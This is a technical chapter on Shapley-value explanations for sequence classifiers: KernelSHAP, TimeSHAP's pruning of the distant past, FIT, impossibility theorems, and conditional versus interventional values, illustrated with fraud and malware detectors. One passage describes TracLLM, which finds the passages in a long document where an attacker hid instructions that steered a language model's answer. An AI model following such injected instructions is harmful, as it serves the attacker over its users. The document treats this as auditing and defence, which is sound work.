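Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's score when only the elements in the coalition $S$ are unmasked. Now unmask the elements one at a time in a random order and note how much the score rises when element $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all $d!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

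Here $N$ is the set of all elements, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the elements of $S$ come before $i$. In every order the rises sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so their averages do too.

The rule handles redundancy well. Suppose again that the function-start detector gives 83 a score of 0.99 if at least one of the four no-ops remains and 0.01 if none does, and take the no-ops as the only players. Whichever no-op joins first raises the score by 0.98, and the other three add nothing. Each no-op comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each receives 0.245, whereas masking them one at a time gave each zero.

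Shapley values work less well when an effect changes sign. In the review containing "not worth the price", the two opposite effects of "worth" average to zero, as they did in the linear fit.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among attributions with one additive term per element, only the Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The terms sum to the score (local accuracy). An element that is missing from the input receives a value of zero (missingness). If a classifier changes so that an element contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, that element's value does not fall (consistency). These properties govern how the score is divided, and they hold for any function $v$ the auditor supplies, including one built on meaningless masked inputs.

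### KernelSHAP

The formula needs a score for each of the $2^d$ coalitions, which is out of reach beyond a few dozen elements. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut that looks very much like LIME. They fit a linear model to the scores of masked copies by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $z$ marks each element as kept or masked and $|z|$ counts the kept ones. With these weights, and with every coalition in the sum, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition. In practice the program imposes two constraints instead: $\phi_0$ must equal the score of the fully masked input, and all the terms together must equal the score of the real one. When there are too many coalitions to enumerate, KernelSHAP samples them and solves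 the same regression approximately.

KernelSHAP's weights differ sharply from LIME's. For a seven-byte input, a copy that keeps six bytes and a copy that keeps only one each get a weight of 1/7, while a copy that keeps three or four gets 1/70. LIME's default weights are 0.96 for the copy that keeps six bytes and 0.05 for the copy that keeps one. KernelSHAP doesn't need the locality assumption because it covers the whole range from a blank input to the real one. However, it gives nearly blank sequences, which are the least like anything in the training data, as much weight as nearly intact ones.

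Most implementations reduce the sampling error by pairing every sampled coalition $S$ with its complement $S^c$, the elements that $S$ leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explain why this works in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). Any $v$ splits into an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S) - v(S^c)]$, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S) + v(S^c)]$, and the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Pairing makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part no longer adds noise. In the review example, the even part is 0.7 when both words are kept or both are masked, and 0.3 otherwise. That difference is the interaction between "not" and "worth". Shapley values discard it by definition, so better sampling cannot bring it into the attribution.

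Their own estimator, OddSHAP, models only the odd part. For a text classifier with 14 players and 1,440 queries, its mean squared error was $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for sampling random orders. These correspond to typical errors of 0.007 and 0.025 in the classifier's output. But 14 players have only 16,384 coalitions, so the queries covered almost 9% of them. An auditor could not cover nearly that share for a log of several hundred events.

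### What to do about the hidden state

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) point out in *TimeSHAP* that KernelSHAP alters only the current event when applied directly to a recurrent network. The hidden state still carries the real history into every masked copy, so the history gets no credit. They consider three remedies.

One option is to accept the limitation, freeze the state and explain only the current event's features. For the byte 83 in the running example, this would divide the score among the numbers that encode 83. The no-ops before it would receive nothing, however much they affected the score.

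Another approach is to treat the hidden state as one additional feature and mask it as a block. This gives the past a share of the score, but only as a single number for all past events combined, so the auditor can't tell the effect of an event a minute ago from that of one last month. The auditor also needs a way to overwrite the hidden state, which a service that accepts sequences and returns scores usually doesn't offer.

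TimeSHAP masks events in the input and lets the network recompute every later state. An early event therefore gets credit both for what it stored in memory and for its effect on later gates. The method needs only ordinary queries to the network, but each query must process the entire sequence again, and one implausible background event can push the network into states it never reached in training.

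### How TimeSHAP masks events, features and cells

TimeSHAP arranges the input as a matrix $X$ with one row for each of $d$ features and one column for each of $l$ events. A second matrix $B$, of the same size, holds the background: every entry in a row is that feature's average over the training data. Take three invented bank events, with training averages of 50 for the amount and 0.1 for the new-device flag:

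| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 | 30 | 900 |
| New device | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To mask event 3, TimeSHAP replaces its column with 50 and 0.1. To mask the amount, it replaces the whole row with 50, 50, 50. If $D_z$ is the diagonal matrix with the coalition's ones and zeros, the two operations are

$$h^{e}(z) = X D_z + B(I - D_z), \qquad h^{f}(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)B,$$

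for events and features respectively. KernelSHAP's regression then does the rest. Masking every event produces the same matrix as masking every feature, namely $B$, so both sets of values sum to $f(X) - f(B)$. They are two ways to divide one total, and it makes no sense to add an event's value to a feature's.

A third kind of explanation treats single cells as players, such as the 900 in event 3. A sequence of 60 events with 10 features has 600 cells, too many to handle individually, so TimeSHAP groups them. It first finds the relevant events and features, which are those whose own Shapley values exceed a threshold (0.1 in the experiments of Bento and colleagues). Each cell where a relevant event meets a relevant feature becomes a player. The remaining cells of each relevant event form one group, as do the remaining cells of each relevant feature. The distant past forms another group, and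 all other cells form the last. With two relevant events and three relevant features, this gives $6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13$ players, and $2^{13} = 8192$ coalitions are few enough to enumerate. TimeSHAP assumes that the important cells lie where relevant events and features cross. This assumption can fail if other cells in the same event as an important cell push the score in the opposite direction and keep the event's total under the threshold.

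*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz et al., 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to irregular time series and to networks that output a label at every step, as the function-start detector does. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) argues that TimeSHAP's event values explain points in time and miss patterns in which several variables change together over a period. It assigns Shapley values to groups of variables within segments of time instead.

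### Pruning the distant past

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a bank's detector of hijacked accounts. The median sequence had about 139 events and therefore some $2^{139}$ coalitions. They sampled 32,000, roughly $10^{-36}$ per cent of the total. To reduce the number of coalitions, they group old events that seem not to matter into a single player.

The algorithm first splits the sequence into the latest event and everything before it, treats the two parts as the only players, and computes their exact Shapley values from four scores. If the absolute Shapley value of the older part is below a tolerance $\eta$, the algorithm stops and groups the events in that part together. Otherwise, it moves the split one event further back and repeats the calculation.

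Suppose that at some split the four scores are $f(\text{none}) = 0.05$, $f(\text{old}) = 0.08$, $f(\text{recent}) = 0.60$ and $f(\text{all}) = 0.65$. Then

$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.08 - 0.05) + (0.65 - 0.60)\bigr] = 0.04,$$

$$\phi_{\text{recent}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.60 - 0.05) + (0.65 - 0.08)\bigr] = 0.56,$$

and the two sum to the total rise of 0.60. At a tolerance of 0.05 the algorithm groups the old events here. At 0.025 it continues to an earlier split.

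The search is cheap. The scores for "none" and "all" are the same at every split, so each split needs only two new queries, and a sequence of 139 events needs at most 278. Bento and colleagues ran it on 1,000 sequences that the detector had flagged:

| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.005$ | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of events to explain | 138.5 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
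| Longest sequence after pruning | 2,187 | 2,171 | 1,132 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 27.3% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation over 10 runs | 1.71 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Shapley values can be computed exactly for sequences of up to about 15 events, because 32,000 queries cover practically every coalition of that many events. Bento and colleagues chose a pruning tolerance of 0.025, but more than 40% of the sequences still needed sampling, and at least one kept over a thousand separate events.

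The last row gives the standard deviation of an attribution across repeated runs, divided by its mean. At 0.98, the two are about equal. If an event's value averages 0.10 over many runs, a single run will typically give a value between 0 and 0.20, and about one run in six will give the wrong sign if the errors are roughly normal. An analyst therefore learns very little about an event from a single TimeSHAP run. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 31% of the mean. Reducing it to 10% would take nearly a hundred runs, or about three million queries.

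A ratio to the mean is largest for events whose true value is close to zero, so the dominant event in a sequence is probably much steadier than 0.98 suggests. Some of the improvement from 1.71 to 0.98 may also arise only because pruning removes many near-zero events from the calculation. However, exact values do not vary between runs, so if the average includes sequences with exact values, the average for the other sequences must be above 0.98. An auditor should repeat the method on the sequence at hand and report the spread for each event.

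### What pruning can hide

The pruning test uses only the summed value of the old events, which can be small because positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, an intruder might change an account's recovery address in January, log in quietly from the owner's home city for several weeks, and move the money in March. If the address change contributes $+0.30$ to the fraud score and the quiet logins together contribute $-0.29$, every split that leaves both on the old side gives the old part a value of 0.01. The algorithm then groups these events and the explanation shows their combined contribution as negligible, which hides both the start of the attack and the behaviour that disguised it. A staged intrusion is likely to produce this pattern because the attacker has an incentive to add reassuring events after a suspicious one.

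Opposite effects in different contexts can also cancel. If the old part of the sequence raises the score by 0.30 when the recent events are masked and lowers it by 0.30 when the recent events are present, its Shapley value is zero.

Bento and colleagues justify pruning partly by noting that recurrent networks seldom retain information from the distant past. That is often true, but an auditor of slow attacks wants to find out whether a particular detector retains it. Their own results give reason for caution, because although events more than five steps back contributed around zero on average, a significant number of sequences had events between 5 and 20 steps back with high contributions.

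Checking for both kinds of cancellation takes little compute. The four scores at each split already contain the two differences whose average is the Shapley value, so the auditor can inspect each difference separately. The auditor can also continue the search after the tolerance is met. Bento and colleagues plotted the old part's value at successive splits, past the stopping point, for two example sequences. In the invented case above, that curve would sit near zero in March and climb to 0.30 once the split moved earlier than the quiet logins. A curve that stays flat all the way back is much better evidence that the past didn't matter than a single value below the tolerance, although it can still miss adjacent events that cancel within a single step.

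### What stands in for a missing step

All of these numbers depend on the background. As with bytes, zero is not a neutral value for many event features, because a payment of zero is itself unusual. TimeSHAP's averages avoid extreme values but produce events that could never happen, such as one with a new-device flag of 0.1, which means neither yes nor no. In the bank's data, about 70% of events were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were changes to account settings, and averaging them gives a mixture that matches no type of event.

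Lundberg and Lee define the score of a coalition as the classifier's expected output given the kept elements. They state that replacing the missing elements with their averages yields that expectation if the features are independent and the model is linear. Neither condition holds for a recurrent network reading a log. As Sarpong and Commey note, KernelSHAP's default way of filling gaps assumes independence, so more queries don't remove the error. *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for medical survival models, raises the practical objection that background values can generate unrealistic data points.

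The obvious alternative is to generate a plausible replacement from the context. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, do this with a method called FIT (feature importance in time). FIT explains classifiers that update their prediction at every step, and it asks which of the observations arriving at step $t$ accounts for the change in the prediction. It scores a set of features $S$ by

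$$I(S, t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term measures how much the prediction moved at step $t$. The second measures how much of that movement would remain unexplained if only the features in $S$ had arrived. Suppose the predicted probability of an attack jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, and would have reached 0.8 with the feature "new device" alone. The first term is 1.76, the second is 0.04, and the feature scores 1.72. A feature that alone would have left the probability at 0.1 scores zero.

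To estimate what the classifier would have predicted from $S$ alone, FIT fills in the other features at step $t$. It trains a recurrent generator, without labels, on the kind of series the classifier was built for. The generator takes the history and outputs a distribution for the next step, including the correlations between features. FIT conditions that distribution on the observed values in $S$, draws several samples for the other features, and averages the classifier's predictions over them.

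The benefit is clearest when the timing is complicated. Tonekaboni and colleagues simulated series in which a switching hidden state determines which feature is relevant, and scored how well each method ranked the truly important observations, with 1 being perfect. FIT scored 0.17 and the next-best method 0.04, a large lead but still a low score. On an easier task, detecting a single spike, FIT scored 0.87, while a much simpler method that replaced each value with a random draw from that feature's own history scored 0.93. In deletion tests on hospital data, FIT led for one of two classifiers and had no clear advantage for the other.

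FIT measures only the immediate effect of an observation. If an event changes the hidden state and affects a prediction twenty steps later, FIT does not count that delayed effect, so it cannot replace TimeSHAP for slow attacks. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) addresses this with WinIT, which sums an observation's importance over a window of later predictions. The user has to choose the length of the window.

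Realistic replacements can also hide an element's influence. If we mask the fourth no-op in the function-start example, a good generator will very probably fill the gap with another no-op, because three no-ops precede it. The sequence is then unchanged, so the score stays at 0.99 and the byte looks irrelevant. The better a generator predicts an element from its context, the less credit that element can receive, even if the classifier uses it directly. With generated replacements, an attribution measures an element's effect relative to what its context predicts, instead of relative to a fixed background.

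Unrealistic inputs remain an open problem in the recent literature. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) divides replacements into three families, namely static backgrounds, generative models and methods that merely blur the information, and describes the problem as one that affects altered series generally. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, make the same criticism of a group of methods that includes FIT. They propose a classifier whose output is by construction a sum over segments of the series, which doesn't help someone auditing an existing model. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) works with existing black-box classifiers. It trains a generator to propose a nearby, plausible series that the classifier assigns to another class, using the classifier's yes-or-no decision as the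 reward. This produces an alternative input rather than a list of contributions, but an auditor could use it to check an explanation that an attribution suggests.

### Long inputs to transformers

Transformers don't have the hidden-state problem, but their inputs are longer and each query takes more compute. Recent methods use fewer queries by searching inputs in groups, by training a faster model to stand in for the classifier, or by training a network to predict the attributions.

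*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the passages in a long document that caused a language model's answer, for instance after an attacker has hidden instructions in the document. It divides the passages into a few groups, estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the $K$ groups with the highest values, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, this takes six rounds and at most 58 queries for each random order sampled, compared with about 200 queries for ordinary Shapley sampling. For $n$ passages, the number of queries grows with $K \log n$ instead of $n$.

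The TracLLM paper tests the method on documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words, cut into 100-word passages, with a malicious instruction inserted at five places. On one of the three datasets, 94% of the passages that TracLLM returned were malicious, compared with 68% for Shapley sampling with a similar amount of computation. Removing one passage at a time reached only 17% because four other copies of the instruction remained, the same problem as with the no-ops. A much simpler method also reached 94%, and took 4 seconds per document compared with 404 for TracLLM. It gives the model each passage on its own and checks how likely the answer becomes. Any one of the injected instructions was enough to cause the answer, so there was little need to consider combinations of passages.

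TracLLM has the same weakness as TimeSHAP's pruning, because it discards a group based on one combined score. Wang and colleagues prove that it finds the responsible passages in two idealised cases, where the answer requires all of them or where any one suffices. In both cases, no passage ever makes the answer less likely, so contributions within a group cannot cancel. TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth or so of each group's contributions, to avoid diluting passages that matter in few contexts. This may well help the search, but the results are no longer Shapley values and needn't sum to the score.

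*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks random subsets of words, records the model's scores and trains boosted decision trees to predict the score from the mask. It then extracts from the trees a formula with a few hundred terms, each tied to a small set of words, and calculates Shapley values and interactions directly from that formula. Its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), recovered such a formula from specially structured masking patterns and needed about 20,000 queries for 100 elements. ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many because important combinations tend to be nested, and decision trees find nested patterns easily. If three words matter jointly, for example, pairs of them usually matter too. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews of 256 to 512 words with DistilBERT, a small transformer classifier. For 256 words, they used about 4,000 to 16,000 queries.

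They also report that SHAP's values predict the scores of masked inputs very badly, sometimes worse than a constant would. This is consistent with Lundberg and Lee's theorem, and the no-op example shows how it happens. Each of the four no-ops has a Shapley value of 0.245, so the additive model predicts 0.255 when one remains, while the real score is 0.99. Over all 16 coalitions, weighted equally, the squared error is more than four times that of always guessing the average score. Although Shapley values divide the credit fairly, an auditor can't use them to forecast what the classifier will do after a particular edit.

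If decision trees stand in for the classifier but cannot represent it exactly, their Shapley values can stay wrong however many of its scores they learn from. A correction estimates the Shapley values of the difference between the classifier and the trees, then adds them to the trees' values. In the 14-player test by Fumagalli and colleagues, this cut the mean squared error from $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, extend the method to interactions and scale the uncorrected version past 1,000 elements. They find that the correction reliably helps with single elements. For interactions it can make the estimates worse, because its sampling noise grows quickly with the number of elements, and they recommend it mainly below 30 elements or with very large query budgets.

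The most radical way to reduce computation is to stop sampling coalitions for each new input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, trains a transformer called Seq2SHAP on stored coalition scores from many examples to predict a Shapley value for every token of a new sequence. For a monitoring system that has to explain thousands of alerts a day, this may be the only practical option. Its predictions may be unreliable for malicious inputs, which are often unlike the examples it learned from. Seq2SHAP also shifts its predicted values so that they add up to the correct total, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are correct.

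## What mathematical results say attributions can and cannot show

Shapley values and integrated gradients must each add up to a fixed total, which makes them easy to read as shares of a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with this property and one other cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing on some basic questions about a classifier, which limits what an auditor can infer from them. Other results concern features that depend on one another, and models that are equally accurate but work differently.

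### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues define completeness as before, but replace the single comparison input with an average over a background distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

A method is *linear* if, for any model whose features do not interact, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives each $x_j the same attribution as it would for $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and the common form of SHAP are both complete and linear, and so is TimeSHAP when it computes exact values. LIME and LEMNA are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

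Take the bank events used to explain TimeSHAP, where the last payment was 900 and the average amount was 50. Suppose the amount adds a term $c(\text{amount})$ to the fraud score, whatever the other features are. By linearity we can look at that term alone, and by completeness its attribution is $c(900) - c(50)$. Here are four invented detectors:

| Detector | $c(50)$ | $c(800)$ | $c(900)$ | $c(1000)$ | Attribution of the amount |
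|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

An auditor who sees an attribution of 0.4 cannot tell whether a slightly smaller payment would have lowered the score (detector A), raised it (B) or left it unchanged (C). Detectors A and D behave identically for payments between 800 and 1,000, but the attribution is 0.4 for A and 0 for D.

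Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on statistical tests. An auditor wants to decide whether a classifier behaves like $g_0$ or like $g_1$ near the input, and sees only the attribution $\phi$. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the auditor decides for $g_1$. The specificity of this rule is its lowest chance of being right among all classifiers that behave like $g_0$, and its sensitivity is the lowest chance among those that behave like $g_1$. For every complete and linear method, and every rule $h$,

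$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs two classifiers that behave like $g_0$ and $g_1$ near the input but receive the same attribution $\phi^*$, as A and B do. Outside that region, each classifier continues along a straight line, with a slope that gives the background average the value the attribution requires. The rule has to treat the two classifiers alike, so its specificity is at most $1 - h(\phi^*)$ and its sensitivity is at most $h(\phi^*)$. These bounds sum to 1.

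The theorem requires the background to put some probability outside the neighbourhood, as 50 lies outside the range from 800 to 1,000. The class of possible models must also contain the constructed functions, which are piecewise linear away from the input. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero or pass their input through, can represent such functions exactly. An LSTM uses smooth squashing functions and can only approximate them, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. This exception is of little help to an auditor, because two LSTMs could still behave in opposite ways and receive almost identical attributions.

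Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so the theorem does not rule out that attributions are informative for the detectors people train. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the function between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and measured how the score changed when they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did so on the images. None of the datasets contained sequences, so how attributions perform on average for recurrent detectors is still an open question.

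An attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Shapley values do. The theorem limits the use of such methods to infer local behaviour, but later papers sometimes misstate it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

### Audit questions the theorem defeats, and testing them directly

The theorem undermines two common uses of attributions. The first is recourse, or working out how to change an input to get a different decision. In security, a customer might want to avoid a false alarm, or an analyst might want to know how an attacker could evade the detector. The second is checking whether a classifier ignores a feature it should ignore. For example, the amount has an attribution of zero in detector D, although the detector's score changes with every change in the payment. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero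 Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect. That inference fails for the same reason.

Auditors can still answer some questions with attributions. In all four detectors, the attribution equals the change in score between an amount of 50 and an amount of 900. If features interact, this equality holds only for the sum over all features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient perfectly measures local sensitivity for very small changes. However, the auditor does not know in advance how small the change has to be, and no change to a byte is small, because even 83 and 84 can begin unrelated instructions.

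Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features and expect it to hold for discrete features with more than a few values, which would include bytes. The construction in the proof does not work for a yes-or-no flag, because if the flag is set in the input and unset in the background, there is no third value at which two detectors could differ. Interactions with other features can still mislead the auditor, as with "worth" in "not worth the price".

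For questions the theorem defeats, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the classifier directly. Suppose the score cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. With $n$ queries at random points in that range, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

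With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number needed to exceed 90% sensitivity at roughly 20,000, which matches a success probability of $0.4^{10}$ per query. At the same rate, twenty features would need about 200 million queries.

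An auditor of a black-box recurrent network rarely knows $L$, but can test byte inputs directly. With the other bytes fixed, 255 queries cover every alternative value of one byte and show exactly how the score depends on it. Four bytes together have more than four billion combinations, so direct testing becomes practical once an attribution or some other method has narrowed the search to a few positions and a few plausible replacements.

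### Interventional and conditional values

A Shapley value also depends on how the method fills in the elements outside a coalition, and the literature has two main answers. The interventional value, also called marginal, draws the missing features from the background regardless of the features that remain. The conditional value, also called observational, draws them from the cases in which the remaining features have their actual values:

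$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

$\bar S$ is the set of features outside the coalition $S$. TimeSHAP's fixed background gives a special case of the interventional value, with one reference sequence instead of a distribution. Sarpong and Commey note that the two values agree in general only when the features are independent, which events in a log seldom are.

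Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with two binary features that are always equal and a function that uses only one of them. For example, suppose $x_1$ records a new device and $x_2$ records a warning email that the bank sends whenever a new device appears. Each feature equals 1 in half of all cases. The detector computes $f = x_1$, and both features are 1 in the case being explained.

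| Features kept | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New device | 1 | 1 |
| Warning email | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional Shapley value of the email is $\tfrac12[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)] = 0.25$, the same as that of the new device. The email's value is nonzero, even though the detector never reads the email field, because the email reveals that there was a new device. The interventional values are 0.5 for the device and 0 for the email.

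Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional values are the right ones for explaining a model. They distinguish the features of the real object from the numbers fed into the program. The inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect one another, so we should ask what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value. By this argument, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut of ignoring dependence between features was correct, and trying to improve it by estimating the conditional distribution was a mistake.

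Conditional values can be justified when the concern is indirect influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a model disadvantages a group through a proxy. An auditor looking for proxies may want a feature to receive credit for the information it carries. In two case studies in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the better choice also depended on the goal. Interventional values were more effective for applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction. For biologists looking for the features behind a natural process, conditional values from a sparse model recovered more of them.

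A security audit usually concerns the detector, which is a reason to use interventional values. Computing them requires querying the detector on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a new device without a warning email. Suppose a second detector, $f' = x_2$, agrees with the first on every real case. Interventional values give all the credit to the device for $f$ and all of it to the email for $f'$, while conditional values are 0.25 for each feature in both detectors. Only the interventional values show that an intruder who suppresses the warning email would defeat $f'$ but not $f$. Attackers deliberately produce inputs unlike the training data, so a detector's behaviour on such inputs can matter a great deal. But many of the mixtures that interventional methods create could never be working programs or possible logs, so an attacker could not use them.

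Interventional values are also much simpler to estimate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Conditional values require a model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model carry over into the attribution.

### Four lemmas about malware features

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) apply this dilemma to detectors that read features extracted from Windows programs, such as byte frequencies, text strings, imported functions and header fields. A program's features all come from one file, and choices such as the compiler or the use of packing affect many of them together. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its real content appears only when it runs.

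The first lemma of Mohseni and colleagues concerns interventional values. If two groups of features depend on each other at all, taking each group from a different file produces samples whose distribution differs from that of real files, since independent draws destroy the dependence. The lemma is weaker than their conclusion that no real program would exhibit these combinations, because even a very slight dependence satisfies its premise, and many of the mixtures could then be ordinary. Their measurements do show clear dependence, with byte frequencies, strings and entropy measures forming a correlated cluster in the EMBER-2018 dataset.

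The other three lemmas concern conditional Shapley values. If a detector uses one feature, and the dataset contains $m - 1$ others that carry exactly the same information, the conditional Shapley value of the feature it uses falls to $1/m$ of what it would be without them.

To prove this, note that any one of the $m$ features reveals the values of all the others. The conditional value of a coalition is therefore $f(x)$ as soon as it contains one feature, and $\mathbb{E}f(X)$ when it contains none. Now add the features in a random order. The first to join raises the value by $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X)$, and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in a share $1/m$ of the orders, so

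$$\phi_j = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X)}{m} \qquad \text{for every } j.$$

Suppose a detector uses only a file's byte entropy, gives a packed file a score of 0.9 and has an average score of 0.1. Suppose also that three other features (a byte frequency, a count of strings and a section size) each determine the entropy exactly, so $m = 4$. Conditional Shapley values then give each of the four features $0.8 / 4 = 0.2$, although entropy would receive 0.8 without the other three. Interventional values still give entropy 0.8 and the other three 0, because changing a feature that the detector does not use has no effect on its score.

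The four equal shares resemble the 0.245 that each of the four no-ops received in the function-start example, but that detector responded to all four. An auditor who sees only four equal conditional values cannot tell whether the detector accepts any of four signals or reads just one that the other three duplicate.

Exact redundancy is not necessary for an unused feature to gain credit. If a detector computes $g(B)$ from a feature $B$ and ignores $R$, the conditional value of $R$ is

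$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

This is nonzero whenever knowing $R$ changes the expected score. The same formula explains the last lemma, on sign reversal. Suppose the detector gives packed files 0.9 and other files 0.1, and half of the files in a dataset are packed, so the average score is 0.5. Let $R$ mark files that contain an installer. If 80% of these files are packed, their expected score is 0.74 and $\phi_R = 0.12$. If only 20% of them are packed in another dataset, which is also half packed overall, their expected score is 0.26 and $\phi_R = -0.12$. The detector is the same and does not use $R$, but an analyst would report the installer as evidence of malice in the first dataset and of innocence in the second.

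### The redundancy experiment on EMBER-2018

Mohseni and colleagues tested the $1/m$ result with LightGBM and XGBoost, two programs that train ensembles of decision trees. On EMBER-2018, both detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.990, where 1 means perfect separation of malicious from harmless files. They then added exact copies of features to the data and measured how much attribution the original features lost.

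For 20 features with one copy each, the lemma predicts that the original features lose half their attribution. In LightGBM, their total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%. When Mohseni and colleagues varied the number of copies up to 100, the mean loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with a median loss of 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution, and others gained attribution.

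The agreement between 0.495 and 0.50 supports the lemma less directly than it appears to, because the lemma is about credit for features that the model does *not* use, and these detectors may have used the copies. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as held fixed, but a trained ensemble of trees has no rule that refers to a column added later. They also explain the results by how LightGBM and XGBoost choose among identical columns when they split the data, which happens only during training. The detectors must therefore have been retrained with the copies present, although the paper never states this. A retrained detector may use a copy in half of the places where it once used the original, and any method that described it faithfully would then divide the credit too.

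The total for the pairs also conflicts with the lemma, under which it should not change. With the copies' 2.262 included, it rose from 4.08 to 4.32. The lemma also implies a 91% loss for a feature with ten copies, but the LightGBM losses stayed between 40% and 50% as copies were added. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that extra copies enter few splits, so the model behaves as if each feature had only two versions. Under the lemma that should not matter, because conditional values give a copy its share whether or not any tree splits on it. Attributions that depend on the splits look more like interventional values.

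The experiment shows that retraining on redundant data can move attribution between equivalent columns while accuracy stays the same. This is a separate problem from the lemma, which is a mathematical result and does not depend on the experiment. A cleaner test of the lemma would keep one trained model and compute conditional values with and without the copies among the players.

### From file features to time steps

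The experiment used trees and fixed file features, so applying its results to recurrent networks requires an inference. The lemmas apply directly, because they place almost no restriction on the classifier and none on what the features represent. Suppose a login always writes the same four lines to a log and a recurrent detector responds to only one of them. Conditional Shapley values would divide the credit equally among all four. Using a generator to replace masked events with plausible ones brings an attribution closer to conditional Shapley values and these faults. TimeSHAP replaces masked events with average ones, which avoids the faults but queries the network with sequences that no system would log.

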